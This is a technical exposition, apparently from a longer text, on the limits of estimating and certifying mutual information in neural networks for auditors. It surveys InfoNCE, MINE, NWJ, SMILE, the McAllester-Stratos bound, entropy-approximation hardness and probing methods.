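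InfoNCE can give an auditor a high-confidence lower bound, up to its ceiling of ln K. The auditor has to test the critic on new data, because a critic that has memorised its training pairs can reach ln K on them even when X and Z are independent. Suppose the auditor fixes a trained critic, restricts its outputs to a range of width 10, and runs it on 1,000 new batches of 128 independently drawn pairs. Each batch gives a value between −10 and 4.85. If the mean is 4.5 nats, the auditor can use Hoeffding's inequality to conclude with 95% confidence that at least 3.9 nats pass between X and Z.

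### Bias against variance

Poole and colleagues compared the bounds on 20 pairs of Gaussian variables, raising the correlation in steps during training. They used batches of 64, which limit InfoNCE to 4.2 nats. In a harder version, they used a random linear transformation to mix the second set of variables, then cubed the results. InfoNCE gave steady estimates that levelled off at its limit. The NWJ estimates followed the true value to higher levels but fluctuated widely.

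A better critic does not remove this trade-off. Poole and colleagues repeated the Gaussian comparison with the best possible critic, which they could write down because they knew the distribution. The NWJ estimate was correct on average, but its variance was high when the information was large and the batch was small. Once the InfoNCE estimate reached its ceiling, its error grew as the true value increased.

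They also proposed a family of bounds between the two, with a setting α that raises the ceiling from ln K to ln (K/α). For batches of K = 64 and α = 0.01, the ceiling is 8.8 nats. This setting gave the best estimates on the harder version of the task. But no bound they tried had both low bias and low variance when the information was large and the batch was small.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved why the variance is so high. Let r be the ratio p(x,z) / (p(x)p(z)), and suppose that the critic is perfect, so that r is known exactly. Both MINE and NWJ still need the average of r over shuffled pairs. The true average is 1, but an average over n independent shuffled pairs has a variance of at least

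(e^I − 1) / n.

The proof takes three steps. The variance of r over shuffled pairs is the average of r² minus 1. The average of r² over shuffled pairs equals the average of r over true pairs, because r is the factor that converts the shuffled distribution into the true one. The average of r over true pairs is at least e raised to the average of ln r over those pairs, which is e^I.

For example, when the mutual information I is 10 nats, e^I is about 22,000. Suppose that one shuffled pair in 22,000 looks like a true pair and has a ratio of 22,000, while all the others have a ratio of zero. The true average is then 1. Nearly every batch of 64 contains no such pair and averages 0, while the rare batch that contains one averages about 344.

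The theorem requires the variance of r to exist. Its result holds for NWJ at every sample size, but Song and Ermon proved it for MINE only in the limit of many samples. An imperfect critic can have a smaller variance, but it gives a looser bound. The number of shuffled pairs has to grow like e^I to keep the variance steady as the information I grows. InfoNCE avoids the high variance but needs just as many candidates to keep its bias small.

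### Clipping the critic

Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, limits the rare, enormous values by clipping e^T in the shuffled term of the Donsker-Varadhan formula to between e^(−τ) and e^τ. They train the critic as an ordinary classifier of true and shuffled pairs. With clipping, the variance of the shuffled average is at most (e^τ − e^(−τ))² / 4n (the printed theorem omits the square). For n = 64 shuffled pairs, this bound is 0.02 when τ = 1 and 86 when τ = 5.

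The tests used 20 pairs of Gaussian variables that shared 10 nats of information, with batches of 64 and a joint critic. The table gives the size of each estimator's bias in nats and its variance, for the original variables and for a version with one variable in each pair cubed.

| Estimator | Plain: bias | Plain: variance | Cubed: bias | Cubed: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 5.9 | 0.00 | 6.0 | 0.01 |
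| NWJ | 3.0 | 99 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| SMILE, no clipping | 0.2 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| SMILE, τ = 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| SMILE, τ = 1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

On the plain variables, most of the improvement over NWJ appeared even without clipping, so it must come largely from the other differences between the two methods. Clipping reduced the variance further.

However, the clipped formula is no longer a lower bound. Song and Ermon put "Lower-bound" in quotation marks in the estimator's full name. Suppose X and Z are independent and the critic outputs 10 for every pair. With τ = 1, the formula gives 10 − 1 = 9 nats, although the true value is 0. Training the critic as a classifier makes such outputs unlikely but does not rule them out. In the 30-nat test by Liao and colleagues, SMILE with τ = 5 gave about 48 nats on the plain variables and 18 on the cubed ones.

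### Three consistency tests

Nobody knows the true mutual information between a photograph and a part of it, so accuracy on real images is hard to check. Song and Ermon instead tested whether the estimates had the properties that mutual information must have. They used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and compared each image with a copy in which only the top rows were visible.

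- **Independence.** With no rows visible, the estimate should be zero, and it should not fall as more rows appear.
- **Data processing.** Adding a second copy of the image on one side, and a version with three fewer visible rows on the other, adds no information. The estimate should stay the same.
- **Additivity.** Two independent images, each paired with its own visible rows, share twice as much information as one. The estimate should double.

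They also included a generative estimator, which models the distributions themselves. No estimator passed all three tests:

| Test | InfoNCE | MINE | SMILE | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | passed | passed | passed | failed |
| Data processing | passed | failed on digits | passed | failed on CIFAR-10 |
| Additivity | failed | failed | failed | passed |

On the additivity test, the estimators that use a critic doubled their estimates only when very few rows were visible. With many rows, the estimate for two images was about the same as for one. The ceiling predicts this for InfoNCE, because an estimate already close to ln K cannot double. An auditor who measured two independent channels together might therefore conclude that the second added no information. Liao and colleagues repeated the tests on digits, and no method passed the additivity test there either.

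Lee and Rhee (2024), in *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, object that such tests can mislead because the true values are unknown. They built image pairs with known mutual information. If X is a random picture of a 0 or a 1 and Y is a different picture of the same digit, the two share exactly 1 bit, namely which digit it is. Ten such pairs side by side give 10 bits. They did the same with numerical representations of film reviews, where the shared bit was the review's class.

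Real data was easier than Gaussian variables in some respects. At 10 bits, the Donsker-Varadhan estimator had a mean squared error of about 10 million on Gaussian variables, but only 9.5 on images and 2.3 on text. InfoNCE was off by about 4 bits on all three. No estimator was best everywhere. NWJ had the smallest error on images at 10 bits, and SMILE with τ = 1 had the smallest on text. These results are encouraging, but stray information in an interface may be much harder to find than the shared information in these tests, which was a set of yes-or-no facts that a simple classifier could read without error.

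Two of their other experiments are closer to an audit. In one, they put the digits on unrelated photographic backgrounds, which does not change the information the pictures share. The estimates fell as the backgrounds became stronger, and at full strength only MINE gave an estimate above zero. In the other, they estimated the information shared between the representations of paired images at successive layers of ResNet-50, a standard image network. The data processing inequality implies that the true value cannot rise from one layer to the next, but the estimates were lower in the early layers than in the late ones.

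### Why a wrong number can still train a good network

These estimators became popular largely because they are useful in training. A developer can train a network without labels by adjusting it to increase the estimated information between, say, the representations of two parts of the same input. Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018) trained an image network this way in *Learning deep representations by mutual information estimation and maximization*, and it outperformed several popular methods that also used no labels. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network on speech with InfoNCE. A linear classifier using this network's representations identified which of 251 people was speaking with 97.4% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for a network trained with labels.

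Maximizing an estimate of information can produce useful representations even when the estimate does not track the true information. Tschannen and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits. They passed the top and bottom halves of each image through separate networks and trained both to maximize the estimated information between their outputs. The networks were one-to-one by design, so the true information was the same for every setting of the weights, and training on an exact measurement would have had nothing to improve. Yet the InfoNCE and NWJ estimates both rose during training, and so did the accuracy of a linear classifier that identified the digit from the top half's representation.

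They then trained a one-to-one network of the same design to make the linear classifier's task as hard as possible. The classifier did worse on this network's output than on raw pixels, although the output carried exactly as much information. With networks that could discard information, the estimate rose while the mapping became harder to invert. Simple critics also led to better representations than more powerful critics, even though the more powerful critics gave higher values of the NWJ bound.

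Tschannen and colleagues suggest that the training works instead because it moves the representations of matching parts closer together and those of mismatched parts further apart, as older methods for learning distances between images do. This makes the content easier for a simple classifier to use, whether or not the amount of information changes. The results of Liao and colleagues fit this explanation. InfoNCE had badly underestimated large values, but a network trained with it produced features that allowed 73.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.4% for MINE.

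The same caution applies when developers train a network to carry less information. Belghazi and colleagues used MINE to penalise the information a digit classifier's internal representation carried about its input, and reached an error rate of 1.01%, against 1.13% for an earlier method. The lower error rate does not show that little information remained. A network can lower a critic's estimate by encoding information in a form the critic fails to detect.

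Ruling this out takes an upper bound, and Poole and colleagues describe one that applies when the distribution p(z|x) of the interface's values for each input is known:

I(X;Z) ≤ E_true[ln (p(z|x) / q(z))],

for any fixed distribution q. For an ordinary deterministic layer with continuous values, this bound is infinite. It becomes useful when the network itself adds noise of a known size, as in the networks of Goldfeld and colleagues. Suppose a neuron's output lies between −1 and 1, and the network adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 before passing it on. If q is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.01, the bound is at most ½ ln 101 = 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits, whatever the inputs are. Ten such neurons with independent noise can carry at most 33 bits, and an auditor can establish this without drawing any samples.

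## The proof that large mutual information cannot be certified from samples

An InfoNCE bound stops at ln K for batches of K pairs, and a binned bound stops at log₂ N bits for N samples. Each limit comes from the formula used, so an auditor might hope that a better formula would remove it. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on The Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no formula can go much further. Their theorem, which appeared in its final form in 2020, concerns any procedure that takes N independent pairs and reports a number B. If, for every distribution of pairs, B is at most I(X;Z) with probability at least 0.99, then for every distribution, B is at most

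2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 0.96.

With a million samples, the limit is 32.6 nats, or about 47 bits. With a billion, it is about 67 bits, so a thousand times as much data adds only 20 bits. An auditor would need about 10¹⁴⁹ samples to certify 1,000 bits. Song and Ermon found that the variance of MINE and NWJ similarly grows exponentially with the mutual information, but this theorem covers every possible method.

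The theorem applies only to distribution-free procedures, but it limits them on every distribution, however simple. If 10,000 pairs come from Gaussian variables that share 1,000 bits, such a procedure will still almost always report 34 bits or less, because one cannot prove from the sample that the variables are Gaussian. More computing power or a larger critic does not raise this limit.

Both probabilities are over the random draw of the samples. The 0.96 cannot be raised to 1, because a procedure is allowed some errors. For example, a useless procedure that ignored the data and reported a million nats one time in a hundred, and zero otherwise, would meet the 0.99 requirement on every distribution.

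### Mixing in a share of one in N

The Donsker-Varadhan bound, which MINE uses, illustrates the problem. Suppose the critic's output T lies between 0 and 50, and is 50 for every true pair sampled and 0 for all of 1,000 shuffled pairs. The formula gives 50 nats. But one in every 1,000 possible shuffled pairs may also get an output of 50, even though none appeared in the sample. A sample of N pairs misses a kind of pair with frequency 1/N with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is 1/4 for N = 2 and rises towards 37% as N grows. If such pairs exist, the true average of e^T over shuffled pairs is at least e⁵⁰/1,000, and the bound falls to at most 50 − (50 − ln 1,000) = 6.9 nats. McAllester and Stratos conclude that, with an allowance for unseen pairs, this bound can never certify more than ln N.

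They then extend the argument to any method, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. KL(P,Q) is the average of ln [P(z)/Q(z)] when z comes from P. Mutual information is the special case in which P is the distribution of true pairs and Q that of shuffled pairs. Suppose a procedure knows P exactly, receives N samples from Q, and reports a lower bound on KL(P,Q) that is valid with probability 0.99 for every P and Q. The proof runs as follows:

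1. Define a new distribution Q̃ = (1 − 1/N)Q + (1/N)P. To sample from it, draw from Q, but with probability 1/N draw from P instead.
2. Q̃(z) is at least P(z)/N for every z, so the ratio P(z)/Q̃(z) is at most N. Therefore KL(P,Q̃) ≤ ln N.
3. On samples from Q̃, the procedure can report more than ln N at most 1% of the time.
4. With probability at least 1/4, all N draws from Q̃ come from Q, and the sample is then an ordinary sample from Q.
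5. If the procedure exceeded ln N on more than 4% of samples from Q, it would exceed ln N on more than 1% of samples from Q̃. So on Q it must report at most ln N with probability at least 0.96, even if KL(P,Q) is enormous.

This result does not apply directly to mutual information, because Q would then have to be the distribution of shuffled pairs from P, and the mixture Q̃ usually isn't. A procedure that knew P exactly could also work out Q and calculate the mutual information. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) and an online explainer, *Why Any Distribution-Free Lower-Bound Estimator for Mutual Information Can’t Beat ln N*, both apply the result directly, on the grounds that mutual information is a Kullback-Leibler divergence. McAllester and Stratos acknowledge that better bounds might exist for the special case of mutual information,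 and they give it a separate proof.

### Replacing the rare values

Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so a certified lower bound on I(X;Z) is also a certified lower bound on H(X). It is therefore enough to show that nobody can certify a large entropy. The proof replaces the distribution of X with one that has a small entropy but produces similar samples:

1. List the values of X from the most to the least probable, and keep the first 34N² with their probabilities. (If X has fewer than 68N² values in total, its entropy is already below the limit in step 3.)
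2. Replace all the others, however many there are, with 34N² new values that share the remaining probability equally.
3. The new distribution has at most 68N² values, so its entropy is at most ln(68N²) = 2 ln N + 4.2 nats.
4. In both distributions, each rare value has a probability of at most 1/(34N²). Otherwise, the 34N² values ahead of it would have a total probability above 1.
5. N draws form about N²/2 pairs of draws. The chance that any pair shows the same rare value twice is therefore at most N²/2 × 1/(34N²), or 1.5%. This is the calculation behind the birthday problem, which asks how likely two people in a group are to share a birthday.
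6. If no rare value repeats, samples from the two distributions look alike to a procedure that only counts how many values occurred once, twice and so on.

On the new distribution, such a procedure reports more than 2 ln N + 4.2 nats at most 1% of the time. Adding 1.5% for each distribution, to cover samples in which a rare value repeats, shows that the procedure exceeds this level at most 4% of the time on the original distribution, in line with the theorem.

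The proof covers only procedures that use repeat counts, whereas a real estimator uses the pixels and the scores. McAllester and Stratos say that the counts contain all the information relevant to estimating entropy, but they do not prove that a procedure using the values themselves cannot do better.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 photographs from some source and their scores. Suppose also that every photograph the network receives is chosen at random from a fixed collection of 17 million, all drawn independently from that source. A random choice among 17 million has an entropy of 24 bits, so the scores carry at most 24 bits of information about which photograph was chosen. With 97% probability, 1,000 random choices include no photograph twice. If none repeats, they have exactly the same distribution as 1,000 photographs taken directly from the source.

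The procedure's guarantee has to hold for every such collection, so it can report more than 24 bits at most 1% of the time when the photographs are drawn from one of them. When the photographs are taken directly from the source, it can report more than 24 bits at most about 4% of the time. In general, a collection of 17N² photographs gives a limit of 2 ln N + 2.8 nats, slightly lower than the theorem's. The argument holds whatever the procedure does with the data, and it applies to continuous values without binning.

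In a favourable case, the auditor can use samples to certify an amount fairly close to this limit. In a deterministic network, the information that crosses an interface equals the entropy of the interface's values. Suppose 10,000 inputs produce 10,000 different values. If the entropy were below about 22 bits, at least one value would have repeated with at least 95% probability. The auditor can therefore certify about 22 bits with 95% confidence, while the theorem's limit is 34 bits.

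### The error in MINE's proof

Belghazi and colleagues had published a theorem that gave MINE a much lower sample requirement, which grows roughly as M³ for a critic with outputs between −M and M. This requirement conflicts with McAllester and Stratos's result. If the theorem were correct, an auditor could subtract the permitted error from MINE's estimate to get a distribution-free lower bound far above 2 ln N + 5 nats for large M.

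The proof misapplies Hoeffding's inequality. The number of samples that this inequality requires grows with the square of the range of the values being averaged. The Donsker-Varadhan formula averages both T and e^T. The proof uses a range based on M for both, but e^T can be as large as e^M. For M = 10, e^T can reach about 22,000, so the proof understates the number of samples needed by a factor of more than a million.

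A small M does not avoid the problem, because the formula cannot give more than 2M nats when the critic's outputs lie between −M and M. To measure more information, the auditor has to raise M, and the corrected sample requirement grows exponentially with M.

### Estimating a difference of entropies

McAllester and Stratos propose giving up the guarantee and using the definition I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z). Their difference-of-entropies estimator trains two models. One assigns a probability q(x) to each x without seeing z, and the other assigns a probability q(x|z) after seeing it. The estimate is

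Î = average of [−ln q(x)] − average of [−ln q(x|z)].

The first average is a cross-entropy. With a large sample, it equals H(X) plus KL(P,q), the penalty for using q in place of the true distribution P. The second average equals H(X|Z) plus a similar penalty. Language models are trained to reduce this kind of average, so the method can use standard tools.

The estimator can exceed the 2 ln N + 5 limit because it does not average an exponential. If a model gives every possible value a probability q of at least e^(−F), then −ln q lies between 0 and F, and rare values cannot dominate the average. For F = 1,000 nats and a million new samples, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured cross-entropy within 1.4 nats of its true value with 95% confidence, so a cross-entropy of several hundred nats is easy to measure.

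Measuring both cross-entropies accurately still does not bound the mutual information. Each cross-entropy exceeds the true entropy by a penalty that depends on how poor the model is. Apart from sampling error, the penalty for the model of X alone makes the estimate too high, and the penalty for the model of X given Z makes it too low. To find the size of the first penalty, an auditor would need a lower bound on H(X).

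If a good pseudorandom generator produces a page of 3,000 digits from a secret 128-bit seed, the page's entropy is at most 128 bits. A model that does not recognise the generator will treat the digits as random and estimate the entropy at about 10,000 bits. If Z is a copy of the page, a second model that sees Z can predict the page perfectly, so the estimated mutual information will be about 10,000 bits when the true value is at most 128. A certified lower bound on entropy would rule out any model that predicts the data much better than the bound implies. McAllester and Stratos compare such bounds to proofs that superintelligence does not exist, and say it should not be surprising that they are infeasible.

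They tested the estimator on 128 pairs of Gaussian variables with three levels of correlation. Each method trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 pairs. The table gives the estimates in nats.

| Estimator | True value 4.13 | True value 18.41 | True value 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donsker-Varadhan | 2.72 | 10.27 | 61.96 |
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| NWJ | 1.99 | 9.25 | 50.46 |
| InfoNCE | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
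| Difference of entropies, Gaussian models | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |
| Difference of entropies, logistic models | 4.13 | 18.42 | 104.16 |

InfoNCE reached its ceiling of ln 128 = 4.85 nats, while the difference-of-entropies estimates came within about 2% of the true values. Training used 384,000 pairs in total, and by the theorem, no one could certify more than 31 nats from that many pairs.

This was an easy test for the new estimator. The Gaussian models had the same form as the data, and the logistic distribution has a similar bell shape. McAllester and Stratos also tuned every method's settings to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the true value, which an auditor could not do. Even with this tuning, Donsker-Varadhan, MINE and NWJ were highly unstable when the information was large.

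Their other test used text, for which nobody knows the true mutual information. They trained a language model and a translation model on 160,239 pairs of English and German sentences, and similar models on 68,348 pairs of related news articles. The estimates were 54.7 bits for the translations and 120.3 bits for the articles. When they shuffled the pairs, the estimates were −2.6 and −2.4 bits.

The estimates for shuffled pairs were negative, while the true value is zero. This shows that the estimator does not report large amounts of information for all text, and that it is not an upper bound. The estimate of 120 bits may be roughly right, but by the theorem no one could certify more than 39 bits from 68,348 pairs. A better language model might lower the estimate by predicting articles more accurately without seeing the related one, or raise it by making better use of the related article.

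Later work tries to make the two models' errors cancel. *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information* (Ni and Lotz, 2025) uses a single network for both models. The network models X given Z when all its connections are active, and X alone when the connections from Z to X are switched off. Foresti and colleagues explain that separately trained models can contradict each other, because the distribution of X implied by a model of the pairs may not match the model of X. If the models agree, the error in the estimated mutual information is at most the divergence between the true distribution of pairs and the modelled one. But that divergence is a cross-entropy minus an unknown entropy, so an auditor cannot certify that it is small.

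### An upper bound from cross-entropy

For some interfaces, the half of this method that estimates H(Z) gives a guaranteed upper bound on I(X;Z). If a deterministic network passes one of finitely many values, I(X;Z) equals H(Z), which is at most the cross-entropy of any fixed model of Z.

Twenty hard yes-or-no concepts can carry at most 20 bits, because they have only 2²⁰ combinations. An auditor could prove a lower limit by training a model q on some of the concept scores and mixing in a 1% share of the uniform distribution, which keeps the code length, −log₂ q, to at most about 26.6 bits for every combination. Suppose the average code length on 10,000 new inputs is 9 bits. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of about 0.3 bits, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that at most 9.3 bits cross on average. This holds for any distribution of photographs, provided the test inputs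 are drawn independently from the distribution the network will receive in use.

The model must be fixed before the test. The entropy of the frequencies in N samples can never exceed log₂ N. With 1,000 samples it is at most about 10 bits, even if the true entropy is 100 bits, so it cannot serve as the upper bound that the online explainer proposes.

The upper bound also requires a limit on the number of possible values. Suppose a very wide hidden layer passes on 8 million bits about one input in a million and almost nothing about the rest. The average is then about 8 bits, but an auditor who tests 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of missing the large message. A longer message would raise the average but be no easier to detect. So if there is no limit on how much one value can carry, samples alone cannot support any finite distribution-free upper bound.

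### Assumptions and small amounts

An auditor who can justify assumptions about the data can certify much more. Suppose the auditor knew in advance that the 128 pairs in the experiment were independent Gaussians with a common correlation. A thousand samples would then determine the correlation precisely enough to estimate the mutual information, 106.29 nats, to within about 0.6 nats. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that relies on this knowledge, because such a procedure can fail on other distributions. For the same reason, it does not apply to estimators that use known densities or assume low-dimensional structure. Certificates obtained this way are only as reliable as their assumptions, and the auditor may not be able to tell from the sample that an assumption is false.

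Ozair and colleagues measure a different quantity, replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence in mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far samples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They are concerned with training. In a video, for example, a critic may need to recognise only a few objects to tell the true next frame from random ones, so training does little to make the network represent the others. The Wasserstein distance avoids the exponential sample requirement, but it depends on the chosen scale of distance and is not measured in bits.

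The theorem does not rule out certifying small amounts of information, either. In *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information*, Stefani, Huber and colleagues (2013) give intervals that are valid for every distribution and sample size when both variables have a known, finite number of values. They first calculate how far the observed table of frequencies is likely to be from the true probabilities. They then find the lowest and highest entropies possible for any table within that distance, and combine these into limits on the information.

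One example resembles the table of wing scores, except that the score is right nine times in ten. The true information is 0.531 bits. With 100,000 samples, the 95% interval ran from 0.516 to 0.551 bits, about three times as wide as the best possible interval. In another example, where the true value is 0.105 bits, the interval ran from 0.053 to 0.157. An auditor could use such an interval to refute a claim that two variables are independent, or to put an upper limit on the information they share. Testing whether the information is zero among cases with the same intended content raises further problems.

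The number of samples needed grows with the number of cells in the table. Twenty hard concepts and 200 species give 210 million cells. To estimate that table as precisely as the four-cell table, an auditor would need about 2.6 trillion samples. If the variables are continuous, binning them gives a valid lower bound, but the upper bound applies only to the binned values.

### Whether reading the weights helps

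An auditor often has the network's weights as well as samples of its behaviour. The limit still applies if the distribution of inputs is unknown, because the argument with 17 million photographs keeps the network the same and changes only the source of its photographs.

Suppose the auditor also knows the input distribution, for instance that each input consists of independent random bits. A computer could then calculate the exact amount of information crossing a deterministic interface by running every input. But with 1,000 input bits there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs, too many to run, so the auditor needs a shortcut.

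Goldreich, Sahai and Vadhan (1999), in *Can Statistical Zero Knowledge be made Non-Interactive?*, studied this problem for circuits built from simple logic gates. In their problem, Entropy Approximation, the input is a full description of a circuit and a whole number k. The circuit's output on random bits has entropy either above k + 1 bits or below k − 1 bits, and the task is to decide which.

They proved that this problem, Entropy Approximation, is complete for non-interactive statistical zero knowledge, a class of problems in which a prover can convince a verifier that the answer is yes with a single message that reveals essentially nothing else. The prover and verifier share a random string that neither of them chose. "Complete" means that Entropy Approximation belongs to the class and that every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. An efficient algorithm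 for approximating entropy could therefore be used to solve every problem in the class efficiently.

Goldreich and colleagues also proved that if every problem in this class is easy, so is every problem in the larger class in which the prover and verifier may exchange several messages. Discrete logarithms would then be easy to compute, but they are presumed to be hard, and some widely used encryption relies on this. So if discrete logarithms are hard, no efficient algorithm can solve Entropy Approximation for every circuit.

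Modular arithmetic gives an example of a circuit whose entropy is hard to find even for someone who knows exactly how it works. The circuit uses two fixed numbers, m and y, where m is the product of two large primes. It picks a random r that shares no factor with m, and tosses a coin. For heads, it outputs the remainder of r² after division by m, and for tails, the remainder of r²y. In a small case with m = 15 and y = 4, the output is equally likely to be 1 or 4, so its entropy is 1 bit. With y = 2, the output is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4 or 8, so its entropy is 2 bits.

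The difference arises because 4 is a square modulo 15 and 2 is not. This is easy to check when m is small. If m has hundreds of digits and its prime factors are secret, there is no known efficient way to tell whether a suitably chosen y is a square. Running four copies of the circuit in parallel increases the difference to 4 bits, but it is just as hard to tell whether y is a square.

A neural network can imitate any logic circuit by using a few neurons for each gate, so the result applies to networks too. If these problems are hard, no efficient method can determine the output entropy of every network to within a bit from its weights. Goldreich and Vadhan (1998), in *Comparing Entropies in Statistical Zero-Knowledge with Applications to the Structure of SZK*, had shown that deciding which of two circuits has the higher output entropy is complete for the larger, interactive class. This matters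 for networks that add noise, because their mutual information is a difference between two entropies.

Entropy can be hard to approximate even for very simple functions. *On Approximating the Entropy of Polynomial Mappings* (Dvir, Gutfreund and colleagues, 2010) studied functions in which each output bit is a sum, modulo 2, of products of at most three input bits. Approximating their entropy is complete for a version of statistical zero knowledge in which the verifier uses very little memory. This holds even if the permitted error grows almost in proportion to the number of input bits.

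These results concern the hardest circuits, and they do not show that networks trained on photographs or text are among them. They also do not apply to narrow interfaces. A 10-bit interface has only 1,024 possible values, so an auditor who can generate inputs freely can estimate how often each value occurs. Upper bounds from counting or from noise of a known size remain valid, because they do not require the exact entropy.

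In principle, a prover could do the hard part of the calculation for an auditor. Because Entropy Approximation belongs to the non-interactive class, the prover can send a message that convinces the auditor that a circuit's output entropy is above k + 1 bits. The auditor can check this message efficiently, with only a tiny chance of error. The interactive class also contains the opposite of each of its problems, so a prover can show that the entropy is below k − 1 bits by exchanging messages with the auditor. However, the definitions allow the prover unlimited computing power, and a developer may have no feasible way to produce either proof for a real network.

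## Probes and the information a limited reader can use

An auditor often wants to know something narrower than how many bits cross an interface in total, such as whether the concept scores reveal if the bird is over water. Samples can support an answer to such a question. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's internal values. The auditor leaves the network unchanged, records the interface's values Z for many inputs, and labels each input with the property Y. The auditor then trains the probe on some of these (Z, Y) pairs and tests it on the others.

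### From a probe's loss to a lower bound

A probe assigns a probability q(y|z) to each possible label. Its loss on an example is log₂ (1/q(y|z)), where y is the correct label, so a probe that gives the correct label a probability of one half loses 1 bit. The average loss on new examples is the probe's cross-entropy. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derive a bound on the mutual information from it:

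1. The cross-entropy equals H(Y|Z) plus the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the labels given z and the probe's probabilities.
2. A divergence is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Y|Z).
3. Therefore I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

If half the birds are over water, Y has an entropy of 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.3 bits then shows that the scores carry at least 0.7 bits of information about Y. They also carry at least that much about the photograph, by the data processing inequality, because the network computes them from the photograph alone.

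This bound can be much tighter than one based on the error rate. Suppose a probe is certain and correct about 80% of the birds, and gives each answer a probability of one half for the rest. If it has to choose, it will be wrong 10% of the time, and Fano's inequality turns that error rate into a lower bound of 0.53 bits. Its average loss is 0.2 bits, so the cross-entropy gives a lower bound of 0.8 bits.

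The auditor can get a high-confidence lower bound from a finite test set by restricting the probe's probabilities to between 1% and 99%, which limits the loss on any one example to 6.6 bits. With 10,000 new photographs and a measured average loss of 0.3 bits, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.08 bits. The auditor can then state with 95% confidence that at least 0.62 bits cross.

McAllester and Stratos's theorem matters little here, because its limit for 10,000 samples is 34 bits and a yes-or-no label has an entropy of at most 1 bit. The entropy of a label with only a few values is also easy to measure, unlike that of an image or a page of text. For a yes-or-no label, the auditor can set the entropy to 1 bit in advance by choosing yes and no cases with equal probability.

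A failed probe, however, doesn't establish whether Z contains information about the label. A loss of 1 bit on a balanced yes-or-no label gives a lower bound of zero, either because the label can't be predicted from Z or because the probe is bad at predicting it.

Some probes in Pimentel and colleagues' experiments failed to extract information that was present. The probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, in eleven languages from the representations in BERT, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a list of numbers that depends on the context. For comparison, they also trained probes on fastText, which gives a word the same numbers in every sentence. In English, part of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the BERT probe's loss was 0.23 bits, so BERT's numbers carried about 3.4 bits of information about part of speech. The fastText probe's loss was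 0.39 bits.

In six of the languages, however, the BERT probe did no better than the fastText probe. In Turkish its loss was 0.36 bits, against 0.23 for the fastText probe. BERT almost certainly never gives two different words the same numbers, so its numbers identify the word and must carry at least as much information as fastText's. The Turkish BERT probe, trained on about 38,000 words, did not learn to extract all of it.

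### The dispute over the size of the probe

A large probe usually has a lower loss than a small one, but some researchers distrust its success. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's high accuracy shows that a network's values encode a property or only that the probe has learned the task. They created control tasks by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and using that tag for every occurrence of the word. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

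Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted inputs, had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on random tags. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was therefore 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons left the accuracy on real tags almost unchanged, at 97.2%, and reduced the accuracy on random tags to 80.6%.

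Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognise.

Pimentel and colleagues reply that there is no information-theoretic difference between a probe learning the task and finding information in the representation. They recommend the best-performing probe, whatever its size, because it gives the tightest lower bound on that information. They also object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which they consider part of knowing a language.

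Their argument explains the high scores on control tasks. A random tag is a fixed function of the word, and ELMo's numbers largely identify the word, so they also carry information about its random tag. A probe that predicts these tags in new sentences is extracting that information correctly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection to control tasks. Its prompt-based probe predicted random tags with 74% accuracy, and by this measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, but another experiment in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a network's values cannot encode random tags.

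Pimentel and colleagues are right that a large probe suits an auditor who wants to know whether information crosses an interface, because it gives a valid lower bound when tested on new data. Selectivity is more useful for studying how a network organises information. Researchers still use control tasks for this, adapting the labels to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than their controls.

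Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the effort of learning to read a property in the measurement. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the network's values for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels. The description length is the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob all the labels, including the cost of giving Bob a probe to decode them. They calculate it in two ways:

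- **Variational code.** Alice sends the probe's weights, with less precision for those that matter less, and then the labels encoded with that probe.
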